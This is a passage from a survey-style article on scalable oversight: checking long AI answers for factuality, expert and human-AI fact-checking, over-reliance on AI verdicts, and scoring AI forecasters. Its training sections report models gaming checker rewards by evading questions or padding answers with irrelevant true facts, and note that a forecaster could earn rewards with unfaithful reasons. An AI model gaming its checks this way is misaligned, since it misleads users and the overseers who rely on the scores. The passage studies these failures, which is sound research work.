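| 64 supported, 64 unsupported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The first response plus 24 true claims about something else | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The measure penalises short, cautious answers, as intended. But it also gives the best score to responses padded with irrelevant facts, unless a separate step removes those facts. SAFE has such a step, but *VERISCORE* dropped it because the step also removed claims worth checking.

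The choice of K is another weakness. *Only Say What You Know* sets it to the median number of supported claims across all the compared models' responses, so adding models that make more supported claims can lower the others' scores. The first response in the table would score 0.89 if K were 20 instead of 64. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the set of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoid K and report the number of supported claims alongside precision.

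### How far to trust the verdicts

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then investigated a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 of them (95% confidence interval about 67% to 83%). This shows that SAFE was right more often than the crowd workers when they disagreed, but it doesn't establish SAFE's overall accuracy, because nobody examined the 72% of claims on which the two agreed and might have made the same mistake.

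Some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes. *VERISCORE* points out that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on the *FActScore* biographies. The annotators had checked those against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims that a web search had supported, passages from the person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of them.

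Two of the researchers also audited the *VERISCORE* method by hand, independently labelling 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A verdict of "supported" is therefore much more reliable than "not supported", and measured precision probably understates how accurate responses are.

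Human judges find long answers hard too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on generated pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. Human annotators picked the better answer 77% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4o with a one-line prompt scored 63%, rising to 81% with a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE. With a more careful prompt, which had the model draft its own answer first, it scored 78% without search and 80% with the tool. Better prompting alone therefore achieved most of the improvement over the one-line prompt.

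### What a search misses

The checker's rejections are unreliable because a true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim that he appeared in numerous plays, but the short extracts from Google did not make this clear, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported.

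A false claim can also pass the check if the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that said a film had won its director various debut awards, although a table on the same site listed only one. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their tool relies only on the model's own judgement to verify what it finds on the web.

Facts also change, so the checker has to compare dates as well as statements. A page that correctly named a company's chief executive two years ago may now support a false claim, and a newer page may contradict a claim that was true on the date the response gave for it. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its checking model to preserve every date, condition and qualification in a claim, and not to treat results obtained under different conditions as contradictions.

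Omissions are harder to catch, because the procedure starts from a list of the claims in the response. Every claim in the sentence about Marie Curie is true, but it leaves out Henri Becquerel, who received half of the 1903 prize. A reader would probably conclude that the Curies were the only winners. Framing can mislead in the same way. A report may correctly state that a drug halved the risk of a disease without mentioning that the risk fell from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. Recall does not detect such omissions, since it counts supported claims regardless of their importance.

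A different kind of test suggests that neither people nor models would easily fill this gap. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for flaws in chains of reasoning. Both found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, probably because an omission leaves no text to point to.

### Research reports and the experts who check them

AI agents now write long research reports with citations, and a checker can start with those. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim by whether its cited source supports it. This tests whether the report represents its sources faithfully, but a source may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it supports the claim. Many claims also have no citation. *ReportBench* (2025) uses a separate procedure for those, and *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has an agent look for outside evidence and mark key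 statements right, wrong or unknown. *CompareDR* records two verdicts for each claim, one on the citation and one on the fact, and does not count a failure to retrieve a source as evidence against the claim.

Researchers need labelled claims to test whether such checkers work, and experts are the natural source of labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate expert labels are. They recruited PhD-level experts, who each proposed research questions from a field in which they had published. The experts then judged 40 claims from each of the AI-written reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the items they saw were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Someone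 who rejected every test claim would have scored about 80%, so the experts must have accepted many false ones.

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims and submit evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The experts' new job was to decide whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4% after one round, then to 85.3% and 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents.

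The agent alone was right on about 73% of the tests, so expert and agent together did better than either alone. Experts who had been wrong in the first round switched to the right answer in four out of five cases where the agent was right, and those who had been right kept their answer in about five out of six cases where the agent was wrong. On 11% of the tests both had been wrong, and the experts corrected none of these. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time experts spent on disputed claims. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

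The finished benchmark contains 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. The older checkers SAFE and *VERISCORE* were right on 55.9% and 52.5% of the test claims, below the roughly 59% that accepting every claim would have scored. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because evidence for a technical statement is often spread across a paper and does not fit in a search extract. Huang and colleagues' agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4% with the same underlying model.

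That last figure is probably too high. Two versions of this agent proposed label changes in the second and third rounds, so its score partly reflects agreement with labels it helped to write. Experts approved every change, which limits the problem, but they could not correct errors they shared with the agent. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger and plan new expert reviews whenever updates change more than 5% of the labels.

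They also reviewed their agent's apparent mistakes on two older benchmarks and found that many were due to wrong labels or ambiguous claims. After the review, the agent's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one benchmark and from 82% to 93% on the other. However, reviewing only the cases where the agent and the label disagree can only raise the score, because it misses cases where both are wrong in the same way.

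Better checking is also expensive. The agent costs about $1.16 per claim, or roughly $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy drops to 76.3%.

### Training a model against the checker

A developer can train a model using the checker's score as a reward. The simplest way for the model to avoid errors is to say less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to give evasive answers that were too short to be useful. The researchers first added a reward for answers that an AI judge considered more informative than the original model's. This hardly helped, apparently because the judge preferred the short, accurate answers anyway. A reward based on the number of claims relative to the original model's answer restored the length.

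Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward that has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. A faster version of the *VERISCORE* procedure takes under five seconds per response instead of two minutes, which is fast enough to run during training. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

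| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

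Even with the precision reward alone, the model still wrote long answers. The 1 added to the denominator helps explain this, since a single correct claim scores only 1/2 while 50 correct claims score 50/51. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 because the model made fewer unsupported claims, while the number of supported claims rose.

The model learned a different shortcut, making true statements that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said almost nothing about him and instead listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. Precision and detail both rose, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 37% of the time. The relevance term corrected the problem and lowered precision only slightly, so Chen and colleagues chose the version that included it. Its precision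 was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims.

These gains were measured with the same kind of check that supplied the reward. Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and for the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the model just learned one checker's quirks. They did not have people verify the answers, citing the cost. Reddy and Karmakar found with learned checks on code that a reward can keep rising while true quality falls, so human checks on a sample of the answers would have made the result much stronger.

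Amatya and colleagues independently reproduced five methods of training for factuality, including Chen and colleagues' method, and compared them on one base model and one set of tests. No method substantially improved on the model without such training. The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it does not refute their results. But the comparison does suggest that gains measured with each team's own model, questions and checker may not carry over to other conditions.

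The comparison shows that a model can appear more factual by saying less. After training with a method called FLAME, the model declined 85% of a set of short questions, up from 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18% to 21.5%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%. Another method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37%, but its biographies contained an average of only 0.6 claims, so readers could learn almost nothing from them.

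Irrelevant claims also appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that wrote at length, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The rates were similar across methods, so the rewards may have failed to penalize this padding more than they caused it. Other researchers try to reward completeness directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, rewards a model for being truthful and for covering verified facts that the original model already knew.

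### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI checkers and people may do better together if they make different mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

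The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. For each sentence, it listed the claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of outputs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence, which was a good guide to how often it was right.

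The human overseers were 475 people recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking. Individually, they matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of about five raters per sentence matched them 80.6% of the time, although an appendix gives this figure as 84.7%. The AI alone matched them 87.7% of the time.

The AI was least accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the human verdict on these sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This gained 10.8 points on 14.6% of the sentences, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

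When people also saw the evidence the AI had found, their majority verdict on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The AI alone disagreed with about 236 of the 1,918 labels, compared with about 205 for the AI with unaided people and about 167 for the AI with people who saw its evidence.

The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% may overstate the value of the evidence. The two groups worked at different times, and many people in the later group had practised in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences.

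### Forms of assistance and over-reliance

Jain and colleagues tested the assistance more fairly in ten experiments run side by side, each with different people. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table shows the results for five of the ten groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The right-hand figure in the third row is an estimate based on the other two.

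| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. This is over-reliance: following an assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. If the assistant is right on a share c of the cases, its overall effect is

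change in accuracy = c × (gain when it is right) − (1 − c) × (loss when it is wrong).

For the version with reasoning and verdicts, this is 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5, or about 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The same assistant would look much better on ordinary sentences, where c is close to 0.9. Showing people the AI's opinion is therefore more dangerous when they receive only the cases where the AI is unsure. A developer who chose the form of assistance by testing each option on all sentences could easily choose the wrong one.

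Showing raters the quotations without the AI's verdict, so that they had to reach their own conclusion, avoided the problem. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a search that led the AI to the wrong conclusion could still have turned up useful pages. These raters took longer than unaided raters, as did raters given any other form of assistance.

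The statistical support for this finding is modest. The improvement over unaided raters had a p-value of 0.023, so chance alone would produce a difference this large 2.3% of the time. If the comparisons for the nine forms of assistance are treated as independent, the probability that at least one would reach that level by chance is about 19%. When Jain and colleagues paid other groups a bonus for accuracy, the evidence again seemed to help (72.4% against 68.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The bonus also did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

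In the debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The debate had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other. Debate prevented over-reliance but did not help when the AI was right, and raters may have ignored it. The text was twice as long as in any other condition, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for a given side. The result is stronger evidence against this simple format than against debates in which each side can expose the other's errors.

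In a third round, the benefit of assistance disappeared. By then, the available raters had done many similar tasks, and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters were 74.1% accurate, about the same as the earlier group that saw the evidence. Showing raters the evidence made no significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

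The likely explanation is that practised raters could find and weigh evidence themselves, so the assistant no longer added much. It could still mislead them, since it was no more accurate than before. Some of the unaided raters had also used the assistant in earlier sessions and may have learned from it how to search. Dividing the work still helped, and overall accuracy was 90.3% when unaided people judged the 280 sentences.

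### Whether the labels can support the conclusion

Jain and colleagues present their results as relevant to supervising AI that surpasses human experts. But their experiment has the same limit as sandwiching, because the AI was judged against labels from careful human raters and got no credit for being right where they were wrong. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, though even a few mistakes could matter because the main result comes from only 280 sentences.

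On those 280 sentences, the majority of unaided people matched about 200 labels and the AI matched about 169, a difference of some 30. If a label is wrong, and the untrained raters made the same mistake but the AI was right, correcting it lowers the people's score by one and raises the AI's by one. The difference therefore shrinks by two, and about 15 such labels, or 5%, would erase the advantage of unaided people. For people who saw the AI's evidence, it would take about 34, or 12%.

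Errors of this kind are plausible. The AI's own outputs disagreed most on the 280 sentences, and the unaided raters found them harder than the rest, so the trained raters may have too. People who search the same web with similar instructions may well be misled by the same pages. Huang and colleagues' specialists scored well below 95% on hidden tests in their own fields, though the claims in research reports are more technical than most of Gemini's sentences. Errors could also have the opposite effect, because the AI learned from human demonstrations and may share some habits with the people who supplied the labels.

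The experiment is therefore good evidence that untrained people and an AI can together come closer to the verdicts of trained fact-checkers than either can alone. It is weaker evidence about what happens once the AI is better than the fact-checkers. People who did not know the earlier verdicts could check the 280 sentences against original documents or data to see how much of the result still holds. Jain and colleagues expect this kind of research to become harder as reliable expert labels become harder to collect.

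### Stronger writers and stronger checkers

The experiment also used one AI checker and answers from one family of models, so it cannot show what happens as the capability gap between writer and checker grows. That would require varying the two separately. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 language models, each of which judged answers from all 15. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All had answer keys, but the checkers saw only the question and the proposed solution.

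Wrong answers from stronger writers were much harder to catch. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every writer had made mistakes, so problem difficulty alone does not explain the gap. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

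On problems of medium difficulty, a checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve such problems. On hard problems, greater ability helped little, and in mathematics accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Checkers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the proposed one, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong.

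Checking facts by search could be less vulnerable to this. A false date is no harder to look up in a fluent paragraph than in a clumsy one, and the checker does not need to know the date beforehand. But search probably protects less against errors in how a report combines its sources, which are the mistakes a capable writer is likely to make. Huang and colleagues' results show how accuracy changes with the checker's model, but not with the writer's. On the same reports, their agent was 72.5% accurate with Qwen3-32B, 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. A test of the writer's effect would give these checkers reports from weaker and stronger writers on the same research questions, with labels that do not depend on any of the models.

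## Forecasts that are scored when the event is settled

When an AI system predicts an event, the outcome serves as the reference label. This label is not available until the event is settled, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a stated probability was reasonable.

### From the question to the score

A test of oversight that uses forecasts has five steps:

1. Researchers write a question, such as "Will the central bank raise its interest rate at its March meeting?", and fix the rules for its resolution, which is the recording of the outcome. The rules name the source that decides and the conditions for annulling the question.
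2. The AI system gives a probability and its reasons, and the researchers store both with the date.
3. Before anyone knows the outcome, an overseer reads the forecast and the reasons, with or without an assistant, and gives a probability too.
4. Once the date has passed, someone applies the rules and records yes, no or annulled.
5. The researchers score the system and the overseer against the same outcome.

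Without the third step, the procedure measures only how well the system forecasts. Most forecasting research leaves that step out.

Scoring a forecast never requires an expert who knows the answer. Suppose a model gives each event in a set a 20% chance, while specialists give each one 60%. If about a fifth of the events then happen, the model was right, and an overseer who sided with the specialists gets a poor score.

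### The Brier score and the number of questions

The usual measure of a yes/no forecast is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, the average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is zero only if f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The table compares two forecasts of an event with a true probability of 70%.

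| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Score if it does not | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

On a single question, the overconfident forecast beats the correct one seven times in ten. It is worse on average because it gains only 0.08 when the event happens and loses 0.32 when it does not. The average difference is 0.04 and its variance is 0.0336, so telling the two forecasters apart with 80% power at the 5% level takes

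n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0336 / 0.04² ≈ 165 questions.

The same noise affects measurements of overseers. If researchers count how often an overseer picks the forecast that turns out closer, an overseer who always prefers the 90% forecast will seem to be right 70% of the time. Averaging the Brier scores of the forecasts the overseer picks avoids this mistake.

The figure of 165 holds only if the questions are independent, and real ones often are not. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the test needs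 about 460 questions. If the score differences for every pair of questions have that correlation, even an unlimited number of questions gives only as much information as 1/0.2 = 5 independent ones.

Correlated outcomes also reward gambling. A forecaster who treated a close election as already decided would have about an even chance of an excellent score on every question that depended on the result. Among many competitors, the leader is likely to be a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that no single event affects every result.

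The Brier score also gives rare events little weight. For events with a 5% chance, always answering 5% scores 0.0475, so perfect foresight can improve the score by at most 0.0475. Improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on even-odds questions counts for about twice as much. An overseer whose main job is to recognise warnings of rare disasters therefore needs a separate score for that task.

### AI and the best human forecasters

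ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks, it releases 1,000 questions about future events, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts.

The questions are of two types. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events such as an election. Dataset questions apply a template to a regularly updated data series. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Dataset questions ask for forecasts at eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others and ask for the probability of each combination of outcomes, so a good score requires knowing which events tend to occur together.

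Dataset questions can produce scores within days, but a market question may stay open for years. Until it resolves, the benchmark compares the forecast with the latest forecast from the platform's human crowd. This gives an early estimate, but the provisional label is again a human opinion.

In the first comparison, on 200 questions, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median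 forecast on market questions. On resolved dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems, which answered different questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that continuously improving systems were being compared with a fixed human baseline. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The systems' parity with superforecasters on market questions was also recent. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led on those questions in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8.

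A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

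Together, these results put the best AI systems level with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Sandwiching therefore no longer works on these questions, but forecasts can still be checked against outcomes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats top people on traditional questions, and asks how far this will extend to others, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Such conditional questions are harder to answer and also harder to score, because there is no outcome to check if the condition never occurs.

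High scores do not always reflect independent judgement. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price on market questions, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system or overseer that only copied the price would therefore have looked excellent. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the human crowd. An evaluation could do the same for overseers by showing everyone the price and scoring only their improvement on it.

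### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Tests that need hundreds of fairly independent questions are expensive if people write and resolve them all. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents with web search do both.

The agents started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. For each one, an agent proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent added precise resolution rules. Further agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after these checks and after duplicates were removed. The questions dated from around the start of October 2025 and concerned events up to the end of December.

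In January 2026, three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 gave an additional verdict on those. To measure the error rate, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The automatic system had recorded the wrong outcome for two of them and had failed to annul another two. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system's error rate is 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

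All three questions that the expert annulled were left without a valid source for the answer. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected. In the other two, the source named in the rules did not publish the figure. The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions, because they tended to accept search extracts without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Fact-checkers that rely on search have a similar weakness.

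More capable models did better on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is less certain than it looks, because the same model also resolved the questions, so its forecasts could share errors with the labels. It was also released only near the end of the forecasting period, so Bosse and colleagues gave it a false date and the evidence that GPT-5 had gathered in October. Some of the events had probably taken place by the time it made its forecasts.

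Even a few wrongly recorded outcomes can distort the incentive to be honest. Log loss, an alternative to the Brier score, is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. Suppose a set of events is certain to happen but 2% of the records are wrong. A forecaster who answers 99.9% has an average loss of about 0.14, while one who answers 98% has a loss of about 0.10, so the errors reward forecasters for understating their confidence.

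### Leaked outcomes and early resolution

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. The test is fair only if no information about the outcome reaches the model. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this information can leak.

The question can reveal the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If that question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved as yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Questions written from news reports after the event can also be oddly specific. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block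 in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask before it happened.

Search engines leak outcomes too, even when results are restricted by date. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to the months before it won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, returned a page that mentioned the prize. The page was dated January, but someone had updated it since. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 favoured articles on US politics, although that date became politically important only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Removing pages with the wrong date would not fix the second problem, because the ranking reflects later knowledge.

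The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which these data are supposed to contain no information, but they offer it as guidance for users, not as a guarantee for researchers. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it described a meeting held in mid-November, though it might have inferred the date from earlier reports. An outcome is safely outside the training data only if the event was settled after the model's release.

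Small leaks can matter because the differences between forecasters are small. In one backtest described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, and 1.65% of its search results contained leaks. Learning the answers to 3% of the questions would improve a score of 0.11 by about 0.003, which is the difference between the AI system and the superforecasters.

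Live tests rule out leaks but can still mislead if researchers score them too early. Suppose each of 100 questions asks whether a different event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about three events have happened and the other questions remain unresolved. On those three, the correct forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a reckless forecast of 90% gets 0.01, where lower is better. Over the full ten years, the correct forecast would average 0.21 and the reckless one 0.57. To avoid this, researchers should include only questions that would be resolved by the scoring date whether the answer was yes or no.

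### Consistency checks before the outcome

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the event is settled. A forecaster who gives 60% to each of two candidates in an election that only one can win must be wrong about at least one of them. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking for such inconsistencies in models whose individual answers people cannot judge. They tested a chess engine that plays better than any human. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to the game, changed the engine's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. A beginner could recognise this as a mistake without knowing which estimate was more accurate.

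GPT-4's forecasts also failed consistency checks. In 10.9% of pairs, the probabilities it gave to an event and to its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a more complex rule about conditional probabilities, 58.8% of its answers were strongly inconsistent. Telling the model to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced the 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong inconsistencies between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

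Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules and measured violations by the profit someone could make from them. In the election example, a person who sells a $1 bet on each candidate at the forecaster's prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The actual measure uses a market with logarithmic prices. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

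violation = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1, and about 0.01 for probabilities of 50% and 60%.

They then compared violations with Brier scores on resolved questions for a range of language models. In the table, a positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
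|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best rule predicted accuracy well, but some of the others barely predicted it on one or both sets of questions. Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a test of general knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks added only modestly to what such a test could have shown.

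A correlation between consistency and accuracy across existing models also may not hold when developers aim for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

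A forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules on opposites and on rewording, though not the first rule in the table. A forecaster who is certain that the losing candidate will win, and correctly works out what follows, satisfies every rule. The same applies to a model that lies consistently. Failing a consistency check can therefore give an overseer a reason to reject a forecast, but passing is weak grounds for accepting one. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to see whether the checks predict accuracy over several years.

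### Training on outcomes

Developers can train a forecaster on resolved questions. If the reward is −(f − o)², the negative of the Brier score, the model gets the highest average reward by giving the true probability. Individual rewards are noisy but correct on average over many questions.

If developers instead showed the model pairs of forecasts and rewarded whichever turned out closer, the model would learn to be certain about everything, even though every label correctly identified the closer forecast. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% would beat the correct forecast of 70% seven times in ten, and a forecast of 100% would beat 90% just as often.

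Training models on the outcomes of events appears to improve their forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes two examples from 2025. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 12,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model (8 billion parameters), which matched commercial models on forecasting tests. In July 2026, the top three submissions in ForecastBench's preliminary rankings came from the company Torchcast and combined commercial models with models the company had trained. The rankings do not show how much of the performance came from training and how much from the rest of the system.

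Training a forecasting model can leak answers in a way that ordinary testing does not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that is first trained on the result of an election and then has to predict the winners of the earlier party primaries, which it can do from memory. Training on events in the order they happened prevents this, but the model has then always seen everything up to the latest event, so the training covers only short-range prediction.

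Outcomes are good labels for training because a model usually cannot make an event turn out as it predicted. This is less true when people act on the forecast. A warning that leads a government to prevent an attack will be scored as a false alarm. Fluri and colleagues note that consistency checks do not handle such forecasts either.

A reward based on outcomes also applies only to the probability, not to the model's written reasons. A model could earn it even if those reasons didn't produce the probability or a person couldn't check them, so it could become an excellent forecaster and remain hard to oversee.

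### Judging forecasts before the event

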